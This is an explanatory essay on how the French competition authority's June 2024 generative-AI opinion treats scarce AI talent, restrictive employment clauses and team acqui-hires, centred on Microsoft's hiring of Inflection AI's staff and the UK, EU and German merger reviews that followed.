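# AI talent and acqui-hires in the French competition authority's 2024 opinion on generative AI

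## Background to spring 2024: the inquiry, the Microsoft–Inflection deal and the rules on mergers

*Opinion 24-A-05*, published by the Autorité de la concurrence on 28 June 2024, is an advisory text on competition in generative AI, the kind of AI that produces new text, images, sound or video. The Autorité is France's independent competition authority. It reviews mergers, fines companies that break competition law and publishes opinions on how whole sectors work. The opinion runs to more than ninety pages, most of them about chips, cloud computing, data and investments. A few pages deal with the engineers and researchers who know how to build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. There, the Autorité raises concerns about large technology companies hiring entire start-up teams. This practice is hard to fit under merger rules,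 which exist mainly to deal with purchases, because a company that takes on another's staff has not formally bought the other company.

### The inquiry

Under Article L. 462-4 of the French Commercial Code, the Autorité can open a sector inquiry on its own initiative. The resulting opinion does not find that any company broke the law. The Autorité said it aimed to improve understanding of the sector, outline possible risks to competition and recommend changes where it saw a need. It expressly did not seek to decide whether any company had broken the bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance in Articles 101 and 102 of the EU treaty, or their French counterparts.

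To impose a fine or an order, the Autorité has to bring a case against a named company. On 15 March 2024, while the AI inquiry was still running, it fined Google €250 million for breaching commitments about its dealings with the press, set out in an Autorité decision of June 2022. Among other breaches, Google had not told publishers and press agencies that its chatbot Bard was using their content. An opinion cannot impose either, but companies can learn from it which practices the Autorité is watching and under which rules it thinks it could act.

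The formal decision to open the inquiry is dated 7 February 2024. The next day the Autorité announced the inquiry and published a consultation document, asking what resources developers need, who competes with whom, what practices companies might adopt and what role minority investments play. It accepted responses until 22 March, and around 40 stakeholders and 10 associations replied. Its staff also interviewed companies, government departments and foreign competition authorities, several of which had already begun work on AI. On 29 May the Autorité heard from Google, Microsoft, the French model developer Mistral AI, the telecoms operator Orange, the French government's Directorate General for Enterprise, and France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors. The inquiry mostly concerned the development of models and dealt only briefly with the products that consumers use.

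On 19 March, three days before the consultation closed, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the founders of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up. Anyone who had already responded did so without knowing about the deal, which became the Autorité's main example.

### What Inflection was

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the AI researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Suleyman was chief executive, Simonyan was chief scientist, and Hoffman sat on the board. The company trained its own large language models, the latest of which was Inflection-2.5, and used them to build Pi, a free chatbot released in May 2023. Most of the staff worked on Pi, which was meant to be a companion, good at conversation and friendly advice. The company promoted Pi's emotional intelligence as much as its accuracy.

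Inflection worked with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it called "one of the largest computing clusters in the world". It had raised more than $1.5 billion from backers including Nvidia, Bill Gates and Microsoft itself, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Its valuation was $4 billion, according to the headline of Robison (2024), *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection is the most ...*. But Suleyman had told Bloomberg after Pi's launch that Inflection had not found an effective business model, and its plan to sell models to businesses was still at an early stage.

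### The terms of the deal

The fullest official account comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the deal later in 2024 and obtained internal documents from both companies. The published version of the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) omits most of the sums and headcounts, but the structure is clear enough. The documents that the CMA cites include a letter of intent of 1 March and a presentation to Microsoft's board of 12 March, so the two sides had been preparing the deal for at least two and a half weeks when they made it public. It had five parts:

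- Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff, in return for a payment. Microsoft's job offers were conditional on this waiver.
- Microsoft then made offers to all of Inflection's employees. Those who accepted ended their old contracts and signed new ones. Microsoft told the CMA that no offer depended on how many colleagues said yes, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.
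- Microsoft paid for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement. The licence was non-exclusive: Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others.
- Microsoft had already given Inflection a line of credit. It now raised the available amount and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- Microsoft agreed to assign some of its new employees to help Inflection with engineering and technical problems for a transition period.

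A start-up that loses its staff to a richer company might sue over the recruitment, or over its former employees' use of what they know about its technology. The waiver dealt with the recruitment. Microsoft told the CMA that the licence was meant to let its new employees use what they knew without the risk of litigation.

The exact number of Inflection staff who moved to Microsoft is not public. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that "several members of the Inflection team" had chosen to join the two founders. The CMA understood that almost all of the team had moved, and the Autorité wrote that Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, whom press reports put at 70. Nadella made Suleyman head of a new organisation called Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist.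 He put it in charge of the company's consumer AI products, above all the Copilot assistant. The teams for the Bing search engine and the Edge browser also moved under Suleyman.

Hoffman sat on both boards. In its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, Microsoft stated that he took no part in the portions of board meetings in which the transaction was reviewed and approved.

### The price

The only sources for the price are press reports and one official figure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* broke the $650 million down into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) reported the same total, in cash. Both agencies relied on unnamed people who knew the deal. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt,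 later examined the contracts, and its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) puts the value of the consideration above €400 million. That is consistent with the reported sum, then worth roughly €600 million, but does not confirm it.

Most of the money seems to have passed through Inflection to its investors. Reuters' source said that the company was using the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some others 1.5 times what they had put in. It can't have paid every investor at that rate, since 1.5 times the $1.5 billion that Inflection had raised would be $2.25 billion, more than the fee. Another source told Bloomberg that investors would be made whole and would keep their shares, but didn't explain how or when they would be made whole. The fee therefore served partly as a purchase price, since investors got money out much as they would have in a sale,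 but without having to give up the company.

### What was left of Inflection

Inflection AI continued with a different business and very few of the people who had built it. In a statement the same day, *The new Inflection* (2024), it named Sean White, formerly of Mozilla, as chief executive and announced that it would concentrate on building and adapting models for business customers. It would offer Inflection-2.5 through Microsoft's Azure and later through other clouds. Hoffman stayed on the board. Pi would continue, with no immediate changes.

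Inflection took a while to rebuild. White wrote in *Redefining the Future of AI* that many more people would join in the coming days and weeks, and the company presented a new management team on 20 May. It also had more computing power than it now needed. According to a Bloomberg story carried by the Daily Maverick, it was trying to offload some of that capacity and seeking a partial refund from CoreWeave. In late August Inflection announced a cap on messages for Pi's free users, to conserve its chips while it built up the business side.

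Deals like this are called acqui-hires. One company hires most or all of another's team, often with a licence to its technology, instead of buying the company. Andreas Mundt, president of the Bundeskartellamt, has described them as a way of "transferring the competitive potential of a target company to the buyer". Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't buy Inflection outright because it already had Copilot and had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

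### Concentrations and thresholds

Merger review in France and the EU applies to concentrations, the legal term for mergers and lasting changes of control over all or part of a business. Buying all of a company's shares is the simple case, but the Autorité noted that a minority investment may also be enough if it gives the investor control in practice. Hiring one engineer from a competitor is clearly not a concentration, but it is much harder to classify a deal in which a company hires nearly all of a competitor's engineers and gets a licence to the work they have done so far. Several authorities examined that question in the second half of 2024.

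Even a clear concentration is exempt from compulsory review if the companies are too small. Authorities could not examine every deal, so legislators set notification thresholds, usually based on turnover (sales over a year). Companies above these thresholds must report the deal and wait for clearance before completing it.

Turnover tests can miss deals involving AI start-ups, which may have few sales. For example, a rule might require at least two of the companies in a deal to each have €50 million of sales in the country concerned. Microsoft, with worldwide turnover of about $212 billion in 2023, would easily meet that threshold in any large European market, but a start-up that gives its chatbot away, as Inflection did, would have almost no sales to count. The CMA recorded that the Microsoft–Inflection deal did not meet the UK's turnover test, which is one of two alternative tests there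 (the other uses shares of supply).

Investors had nonetheless valued Inflection at $4 billion. The two figures differ so much because turnover measures what a company has already sold, while investors in a young AI company pay for what its team might build. The CMA considers that existing intellectual property in this field is unlikely to stay competitive unless people with the right expertise keep developing the product, which makes the team even more important. A start-up can therefore be most valuable to a large competitor in the years when its turnover is least likely to meet the threshold for merger review.

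Some countries have added a second kind of threshold, based on the value of the deal. In Germany, a transaction worth more than €400 million can require review even when the target has little turnover, provided that the target has substantial operations in the country. For digital companies, the German authority accepts monthly active users as a substitute for sales when it judges that condition, according to a law-firm note on LexBlog. This makes sense for a free product, but a valuable company with few German users stays outside the rule. Austria has a similar system with lower thresholds.

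In spring 2024, Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation offered another way to review small deals. It lets a member state ask the European Commission to review a merger that has no EU dimension, meaning one too small for the EU's own thresholds. It was uncertain how far that power extended, and the Autorité was still waiting for the EU's Court of Justice to rule on the article when it presented its opinion in slides entitled *The competitive functioning of the generative AI sector*.

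### Abuse of dominance

Competition authorities can also act after the event. A company is dominant when it has enough market power to behave largely without regard to competitors and customers. Dominance is lawful, but Article 102 of the EU treaty and French law forbid companies from abusing it by unlawfully shutting out competitors or exploiting customers. The Autorité cited the Google Android case as an example. Google let phone makers pre-install its app store and search engine only if they promised not to sell devices running versions of Android that it had not approved. The European Commission fined Google, and the EU's General Court found that the practice had strengthened Google's dominance in search and discouraged innovation. Google's appeal was pending when the Autorité wrote.

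The rule against abuse of dominance can apply to team hiring whatever the start-up's turnover, but the burden of proof is much heavier than in a merger review. The authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and then show that the conduct was abusive. Companies under merger review have to wait for permission, whereas by the end of an abuse case the engineers may have worked for their new employer for years. The first two steps were already a problem in June 2024, when the Autorité thought it premature to draw firm conclusions about what the relevant markets in generative AI were or how much power particular companies had in them.

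## June 2024: what the opinion says about scarce skills, restrictive clauses and team hiring

The Autorité lists technical skill among the barriers to entry in generative AI, alongside computing power, data and funding. Its worry about team hiring depends on these skills being scarce. If a start-up could easily replace the engineers it lost, a richer company could hire them all without doing much harm to competition.

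### Why the skills are scarce

A developer of foundation models needs people with advanced knowledge of data science and machine learning, and of language processing or computer vision, depending on the model. It also needs engineers who can write the code and set up the systems that run it efficiently. According to the Autorité, engineers must know the theory and also have worked with neural networks, particularly transformers, the design behind today's large language models.

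Much of the difficulty lies in choosing hyperparameters, the settings for a training run, such as how strongly the model adjusts itself after each batch of data. Changing one can alter the effect of the others, so an engineer can't find the best value for each in turn. The Autorité concluded that people can master these settings only through practice. Practice at full scale is expensive. The Autorité quotes an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $78 million. Few employers can offer that experience, so the people who have it have probably worked for one of them.

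Large companies also attract people in more ordinary ways. The Autorité mentions salaries, shares and stock options, fringe benefits, career prospects and comfortable in-house research laboratories. Google's new AI centre in Paris, for example, has a budget of €300 million and is expected to bring together more than 300 researchers. A large company can also access a start-up's expertise through a partnership, without hiring anyone. None of this is unlawful in itself. Companies normally compete for staff by offering higher pay and better equipment, and the staff benefit.

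The evidence for a shortage is mixed. One stakeholder told the Autorité that a growing number of data scientists and engineers were entering the sector. The Autorité also acknowledged that language models do not require very large teams. Mistral AI announced its first model in September 2023, a few months after its founding, and had only 22 employees that December. The Autorité gives no figures for salaries or vacancies in AI, and one of its sources for the shortage is a report by Numeum, a trade body, about the French digital sector as a whole.

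The new arrivals should ease the shortage of general skills, but they still need large training runs to learn on. Mistral's example is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that a few people with the right experience can enter the market. However, a competitor could hire away such a company's entire staff with 22 job offers.

### Clauses that keep staff in place

The Autorité first considers the risk that large digital companies might stop skilled employees from leaving. French law starts from the freedom to work. Article L. 1121-1 of the Labour Code allows restrictions only where the nature of the task justifies them and they are proportionate to their aim.

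A non-competition clause is a term in an employment contract that bars an employee from doing competing work for a time after leaving. It is valid in France only if it protects a legitimate interest of the company, is limited in time and space, targets a specific activity and compensates the employee financially. The compensation makes the clause expensive to use on a whole research team, which is a bigger obstacle for a start-up than for Google.

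The Autorité contrasted this with the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had announced a ban on most non-competition clauses in April 2024, with an exception for senior executives' existing clauses. The ban never took effect, because a federal court in Texas blocked the FTC from enforcing it nationwide on 20 August 2024, fifteen days before it was due to start. The agency voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals and removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the FTC's chairman objected that the rule cancelled thirty million existing contracts and overrode the laws of all fifty states. Non-competition clauses are now governed by state laws and individual FTC cases, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's note *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions*.

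A non-solicitation clause is a term in a contract between companies, so the employee doesn't sign it. Suppose an IT consultancy places an engineer with a client for a year. The consultancy may want the client to promise not to hire that engineer, and to pay compensation if it does. The parties usually base the amount on the engineer's monthly salary. The money goes to the consultancy, although the engineer loses a possible job. The Autorité notes that in 2012 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that such a clause is neither a variant nor a clarification of a non-competition clause. The conditions for non-competition clauses therefore don't seem to apply automatically.

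Competition law is strictest on no-poach agreements, in which companies promise, in writing or tacitly, not to recruit each other's employees. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition by object or by effect. An agreement restricts competition "by object" when it is harmful enough by its nature that an authority need not prove its effects on the market. *Antitrust in Labour Markets* (Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz, 2024), a European Commission policy brief that the Autorité cites, puts most no-poach agreements in that category. The brief compares them to price fixing and to competitors dividing up their sources of supply, according to *Competition Law and Labour Markets*, a summary by the law firm Ganado.

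The Autorité de la concurrence's English translation mistakenly uses "non-waiver agreements" here. The French original, *Avis 24-A-05* (2024), is the only authentic version and uses *accords de non-débauchage*, the same term it uses for no-poach agreements three paragraphs earlier.

The Commission's brief leaves a little room for lawful no-poach clauses. Wolters Kluwer's *The Assessment of Labor Market Collusion* explains that a clause may be an ancillary restraint, meaning a necessary part of a legitimate wider deal, or may qualify for the exemption in Article 101(3). The companies must show that any claimed benefits are real and significant. Even then, a less restrictive tool might achieve the same aim, such as a non-competition clause that complies with national law.

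The Autorité gives two examples of enforcement. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach each other's employees directly. Most of these agreements bound both sides, but the one between Google and Intuit restricted only Google. The case ended in a settlement. In France, the Autorité penalised three makers of floor coverings in 2017, partly for a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to canvass each other's staff.

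It is hard to tell from the French case how large a fine a no-poach agreement alone would bring. The Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité has imposed sanctions totalling €302 million* describes how managers from Forbo, Gerflor and Tarkett met secretly in hotels and used dedicated telephone lines to agree on minimum prices and price rises. Hiring policy was one of several other topics. The fines covered the whole cartel and an exchange of confidential information through the trade association. A French case focused on hiring was already under way when the opinion appeared, but the Autorité did not decide it until 2025.

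EU law on no-poach agreements has become clearer since the opinion. In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave its first ruling on a standalone no-poach agreement, according to the law firm Ashurst. The case, *The no-poach of players agreement concluded by Portuguese football clubs* (2026), concerned clubs that had agreed in April 2020 not to recruit players who ended their contracts because of the pandemic. The Court told the Portuguese court to examine the agreement's content, context and aims before deciding whether it restricted competition by object. If it did not, the clubs could still try to justify it by a legitimate public interest, such as keeping the sporting season regular. It is hard to see what equivalent AI companies could offer, since wanting to keep expensive researchers is the ordinary motive for a no-poach agreement rather than an exceptional circumstance.

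### Hiring that takes staff from a competitor

The Autorité then describes an "additional area of concern", the recruitment of whole teams or strategic employees by digital giants. It gives two examples, both involving Microsoft. They are the Inflection deal and the brief recruitment of Sam Altman in November 2023, between his dismissal by OpenAI's board and his return.

Altman's case is a weak example of harm to a competitor, since OpenAI kept its chief executive. If anything, it shows how much power employees can gain from the option to change employers. Nocke, Bar-Isaac and Johnson (2025) point out in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, slides for a CMA workshop, that the threat of moving to Microsoft let OpenAI's workers overturn the board's decisions.

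Merger review aside, the Autorité thinks that team hiring could be an attempt to exclude competitors, and so an abuse of dominance. Without enough talent, other developers might be unable to train models that compete with the giants' models. The English version attributes this to the "scarcity" of talent, but the French word is *raréfaction*, which means talent is becoming scarcer. The French fits the theory better, because each team a giant hires leaves fewer people for everyone else.

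The Autorité cites no precedent for this theory and doesn't set out what a claimant would have to prove. Under the general law on abuse, a claimant would have to show that the hiring company was dominant, that the hiring went beyond normal competition for staff, and that it was at least capable of shutting competitors out. Inflection would be a difficult test case because the company agreed to the deal, it had yet to find an effective business model, and Microsoft put the team to work on its own products. Inflection's consent wouldn't rule out a claim, since competition law also protects customers and other competitors. But a claimant would need to explain why the loss of one team of about 70 people left other developers unable to compete.

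*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) uses an economic model to give one reason why a company might hire people it can't use well. Two equal firms compete, and a start-up works in an unrelated market. Each firm may be a good or a bad match for the start-up's team, and one firm gets the first chance to buy the start-up. If that firm is a bad match, it loses 1 by buying. If it doesn't buy and its competitor is a good match, the competitor buys the start-up and the first firm loses 5. A badly matched firm therefore expects to lose less by buying whenever the chance that its competitor is a good match is above 20%.

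Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. They argue that it can be worse than hoarding a technology, because the owner of a technology can license it to whoever would use it best, while nobody owns an employee. But a ban on acqui-hires would also block good matches. They find that a ban has the most scope to help consumers when good matches are neither very rare nor very common, and an authority would struggle to measure how common they are.

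The model supports the idea that a company may hire people partly to keep them from a competitor. It fits less well with the legal tool the Autorité proposes, because neither firm is dominant in the basic version, so the law on abuse of dominance would not apply to such hiring.

French civil law offers a more established remedy, an action for unfair competition, which the Autorité calls "tried-and-tested". A company that loses staff to a mass recruitment campaign, or to one aimed at key employees, can sue for damages. It has to show that the recruitment was carried out unfairly, that this disorganised its business and that it suffered a loss as a result, but it doesn't have to define a market or prove dominance.

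Only the company that lost its staff can bring this civil action, and it can give up its claim for a payment, as Inflection did. The action therefore works against a hostile raid, but probably not against a friendly acqui-hire in which the start-up's owners do well and customers or employees lose out.

### How an acqui-hire can hold down pay

In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) argue that a large company that wants only a start-up's people also pays the start-up's investors because this removes the other bidder for those people. Monopsony power is a buyer's power to keep prices low when it faces little competition, which here means an employer's power to keep pay low.

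The basic model has one employee, one start-up and one large company. The employee produces *S* at the start-up and *A* at the large company. The employee also gets a private benefit *b* from working at the start-up, such as pride in its mission. Neither employer can pay less than a minimum wage *w*. Suppose *S* is 10, *A* is 12, *b* is 3 and *w* is 2.

- **If the large company makes a job offer,** the two employers bid against each other. The large company can go no higher than 12. The start-up can keep the employee by paying 9, because 9 plus the private benefit of 3 is worth as much.
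- **If the large company buys the start-up,** it offers the owners 8, which is what they would earn by refusing and paying the employee the minimum of 2. They accept. The large company is now the only employer left, so it pays the employee 2 as well. It has spent 10 on someone who produces 12.

The employee ends up with 2 instead of 12, which is less than the 5 they would have had from the minimum wage and the private benefit if the large company had never appeared. The move also reduces the total value created, from 13 at the start-up (including the private benefit) to 12 at the large company. In general, direct hiring moves the employee only when *A* is greater than *S* plus *b*, while buying the start-up does so whenever *A* is greater than *S*.

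The result doesn't require private benefits. In another version, the large company can offer the employee a job if the owners refuse to sell. If *b* is zero and *A* is 9, the employee is more productive at the start-up. The owners expect to have to pay 9 to keep an employee who produces 10, which would leave them a profit of 1. If the large company has all the bargaining power, it can buy them out for 1, pay the employee 2 and keep 6.

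Some evidence fits the model. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a study in which employees who arrived through an acquisition stayed for 1.75 years on average, against 3.1 years for comparable direct hires. They may have left sooner because the acquisition took away a job they preferred, or for other reasons, such as a poor fit with the new employer. Another study cited by Bar-Isaac and colleagues found that a typical acqui-hire in technology involved about six workers and cost single-digit millions of dollars. The Inflection deal was around a hundred times larger.

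The model supports the Autorité's warning that a concentration of talent in a few companies could distort the labour market and harm employees. It leaves out competition between products, so it doesn't support the theory that team hiring excludes competitors from AI.

It also assumes that the large company buys the start-up, which Microsoft did not do. The payments to Inflection may have had a similar effect, since they rewarded the company for letting its team go instead of bidding to keep it. It is unclear whether they held down pay, because there are no public figures for what the staff earned before and after the move, and well-known AI researchers may have had offers from several other companies. Bar-Isaac and colleagues expect competition of that kind to make acqui-hiring less attractive.

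Direct hiring looks much better in the model. In the basic version, it puts the employee where total value is highest, and the employee always prefers it to an acqui-hire. This suggests that an authority should worry less about how many people move than about what the large company pays the start-up and what the start-up gives up in return.

### When one remedy makes the other problem worse

Team hiring depends on employees being free to leave, which restrictive clauses prevent. If authorities weaken non-competition clauses, researchers at Google can more easily join a start-up, but Google can also more easily hire the start-up's researchers. Strict limits on team hiring would protect start-ups but deny their employees some of the best offers they are likely to get.

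The Autorité accepts that restrictive clauses can have legitimate aims, such as protecting trade secrets and a company's investment in training. It wants developers to be able to recruit and retain skilled people, and tells large digital companies to refrain from unfair or anticompetitive practices. It does not explain how to weigh a start-up's need to keep its staff against employees' freedom to leave.

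Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion*, the economist Cestone concludes that the overall effect of non-competition clauses on acqui-hires in the Bar-Isaac model is not obvious. The clauses make direct hiring harder, which should push a large company towards buying the start-up, but they also strengthen the start-up's position if it refuses to sell, which raises the price.

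A start-up might instead ask a large company to promise not to hire its staff. Such a promise would be very close to a no-poach agreement. It might be lawful as a necessary part of a real partnership, but without one, competition authorities generally regard this kind of promise as unlawful by object.

The Autorité found that such restrictions did not seem to raise particular concerns among stakeholders for the time being, and concluded only that vigilance was required. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that there was no problem. The written consultation was nearly over when the Inflection deal became public, and none of the six organisations at the hearing in May represented employees. Start-up founders and investors also have little reason to complain about a kind of deal that may one day pay them.

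## June to November 2024: does hiring a team count as a merger?

To review a team hire under merger rules, an authority has to establish that the deal is a merger and that it falls within the authority's jurisdiction. The Autorité raised the first question in June 2024 but did not settle it. By the end of November, the British, EU and German authorities had each concluded that the Microsoft–Inflection deal was a merger, but only the British authority had found that it had jurisdiction to review it.

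### The opinion's answer

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024) states in paragraph 274 that merger rules may apply to team hiring. It refers to paragraph 295 onwards, but those paragraphs are about minority investments. Inflection comes up just before them, in the last point of paragraph 293, where the Autorité notes that Microsoft's hiring had led to discussions about whether this kind of practice could be a merger. The Autorité gives no view of its own, but cites a press report in which Andreas Mundt of the Bundeskartellamt compared the hiring to a 2017 case of evading a merger veto.

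An investment counts as a merger if the investor can exercise decisive influence over the company's activity. Under Article L. 430-1 of the French Commercial Code, this influence can come from "rights, agreements or other means", so the size of the stake is only one factor. Veto rights, the power to appoint executives and exclusive commercial contracts can all matter. An investor may not need voting rights. In 1991 the Autorité's predecessor found that Gillette had decisive influence over Eemland, which owned the Wilkinson brand, through convertible bonds and agreements about the brand's commercial policy.

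This test is flexible, but it measures influence over a company that carries on with its business. Microsoft, however, gained most of Inflection's staff. An authority reviewing an acqui-hire therefore needs to ask whether a team, perhaps with a licence, amounts to part of a business, which the Autorité did not discuss.

### Two routes for deals below the thresholds

The Autorité had more to say about jurisdiction. It named two ways to examine a deal that is too small for compulsory review.

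One was an Article 22 referral. Since 2021 the European Commission had been willing to accept referrals even from member states that could not review the deal themselves. The Autorité called this an appropriate response to harmful deals that escape national control. But on 21 March 2024, two days after Microsoft announced the Inflection hires, Advocate General Emiliou, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, had argued that Article 22 gave the Commission no such power. The Autorité wrote that the issues would need reconsidering if the Court agreed.

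The other route came from the Court's *Towercast* judgment of March 2023, which held that a national authority may examine a merger as a possible abuse of dominance even if it is below every threshold and nobody has referred it to the Commission. According to Vogel & Vogel (2023), the Court relied partly on the preamble to the EU Merger Regulation, which treats the bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance as applicable to mergers but not sufficient to control all of them. The law firm De Brauw (2023) warned that the ruling made mergers less certain for companies and noted that the Belgian authority had already opened an investigation into a takeover by Proximus.

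Whether a team hire is a merger matters much less under this second route, since the ban on abuse can apply either way. But the authority still has to prove dominance. *Towercast* also concerned competition on a national market, whereas the UK authority later treated chatbots and foundation models as global markets. In a French case, the authority might have to explain why competition in France should be looked at separately.

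In May 2024 the Autorité extended the *Towercast* reasoning to agreements between companies, which can be unlawful even when no company is dominant. Its investigators had accused three rendering companies, which process animal carcasses, of dividing up territory by selling parts of their businesses to each other. The companies replied that *Towercast* covered only abuse of dominance. The Autorité disagreed, but dismissed the case. The same reasoning could in principle apply to the contracts between Microsoft and Inflection, but the Autorité doesn't suggest this, and it would have to show that the contracts had the aim or effect of restricting competition.

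### Ten proposals and none on hiring

None of the opinion's ten proposals is specifically about hiring. Three are about applying existing digital rules to AI, three about public supercomputers and two about data. Proposal 4 asks competition authorities to remain vigilant and use all their tools, which is broad enough to include team hiring.

Proposal 10 is the closest, but it concerns information on minority investments. Article 14 of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" to tell it about planned mergers in the digital sector. The Autorité suggested that the notification form also cover the gatekeeper's minority investments in the same sector as the target. As a stricter option, it suggested amending the Act so that gatekeepers would report such investments systematically.

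The Commission might have learned something about Inflection from this, because Microsoft had taken part in the company's fundraising rounds before hiring its staff. But Microsoft would not have had to report the hiring itself. A gatekeeper has to report a team hire only if it is a concentration, and Microsoft has always maintained that this one wasn't.

The Autorité thought existing law could deal with most concerns about agreements between companies, "pending a decision by the CJEU on Article 22". The CJEU gave its decision less than ten weeks later.

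### September 2024: the Court of Justice closes the referral route

The case was about Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, buying Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer. The deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of the member states that referred it. The Autorité had made the first referral request, in 2021.

On 3 September 2024 the Court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *European Antitrust Bimonthly Bulletin* (2024) explains that this overturned the policy of accepting requests from national authorities that lacked jurisdiction themselves. The Commission also may not encourage such requests. It withdrew its decisions against the two companies, including an order to unwind the deal and a record €432 million fine for completing it too early, according to A&O Shearman's *Antitrust in focus* (2024).

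The Commission later withdrew its 2021 guidance as well. According to Plesner's *European Commission formally withdraws its 2021 Article 22 EUMR guidance*, the Commission had adopted the policy because it had seen a gradual increase in mergers involving companies that had little or no turnover but were, or might become, significant competitors. AI start-ups present the same difficulty, and the judgment did not remove it.

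The Court left the definition of a concentration unchanged. A member state can still use Article 22 to refer a deal that it has the power to review itself. France had a merger control system, so it could no longer refer a deal that fell below its own thresholds. Luxembourg has no merger control system, and the EU's General Court has since confirmed that the Commission can in principle accept its requests, according to the European Commission's *Brasserie Nationale and Munhowen v Commission*.

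### The UK: a merger, but a harmless one

The CMA decided its case the next day, 4 September, and published its reasons on 24 October. Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) calls this the first published decision by a competition authority on an acqui-hire.

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. A buyer that acquires only "bare assets", such as machines or individual workers, has not acquired an enterprise. Following a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have got by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market.

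Microsoft said it had not. Its main arguments were that:

- the employees had resigned individually and accepted individual offers, as people do in any free labour market;
- Inflection still owned its products and technology, and so controlled their commercial future;
- the new employees worked only on Microsoft's projects, so nobody at Microsoft was continuing Inflection's business.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal instead of its form. It found that Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products immediately. Recruiting the same number of engineers one by one would not have provided this. The CMA concluded from both companies' internal documents that the team was continuing at least Inflection's work on consumer AI, although the published version omits their contents. It made no difference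 that the employees had signed new contracts, or that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted.

The CMA also concluded that acquiring the core team with its know-how would have been enough on its own, and the licence only reinforced the finding. This is the most important part of the decision for later deals, since a company could not avoid UK merger rules just by leaving out the licence. Not every group hire is a merger, though, because the CMA's reasoning depends on the team being the core of the business and on its work continuing at the new employer.

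#### How the CMA got jurisdiction

Since the deal failed the UK's turnover test, the CMA relied on the share-of-supply test, which requires the two businesses to supply the same kind of product and together account for at least 25% of it in the UK. The CMA has wide discretion over how to measure this share. It chose visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, the month before the deal. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of those visits.

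Almost all of this came from ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. Microsoft's own Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5% of visits. Without ChatGPT, their combined share would have been at most 10%, and the deal would have failed this test too, at least on the measure the CMA used. A large company without a stake in a leading chatbot might have been able to hire the same team without UK review.

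#### Why the CMA cleared it

Having established jurisdiction, the CMA asked whether there was a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models. It found none, mainly because Inflection had been a weak competitor:

- Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits, well behind the ninth. Its share stayed broadly stable between January and April 2024, while many competitors grew.
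- Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection, although Microsoft regularly monitored other competitors.
- Other developers either described Inflection as one of many or did not know it well enough to comment. Several said that its speciality, emotional intelligence, was not unique to Pi.
- The potential business customers who responded saw nothing that made Inflection's models stand out.

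The web data left out visits through mobile apps, and Microsoft had picked the 14 chatbots on what it called an ad hoc basis. But the CMA put limited weight on the exact shares, and the other evidence supported the same conclusion. The CMA accepted that Inflection had a talented team, but judged that the company would probably have kept struggling to turn its ambitions into products.

The CMA examined what customers lost when Inflection stopped competing with Microsoft. It did not examine whether repeated team hires might leave other developers short of engineers, or how such deals affect pay, so the clearance doesn't resolve the Autorité's concern about scarce talent. Because the clearance was based on Inflection's weakness, it also wouldn't protect a similar deal for a stronger start-up. In remarks carried by Computer Weekly, Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said it was important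 to be clear where the CMA has jurisdiction over such arrangements.

### The EU: a concentration that the Commission could not review

The European Commission had been preparing its own review. In July 2024, after getting information from both companies, it concluded that the deal met all the criteria for an Article 22 referral and invited the member states to refer it. Seven did, but all of them withdrew their requests after the *Illumina/Grail* judgment. On 18 September, a day before its deadline, the European Commission (2024) announced that it would take no decision.

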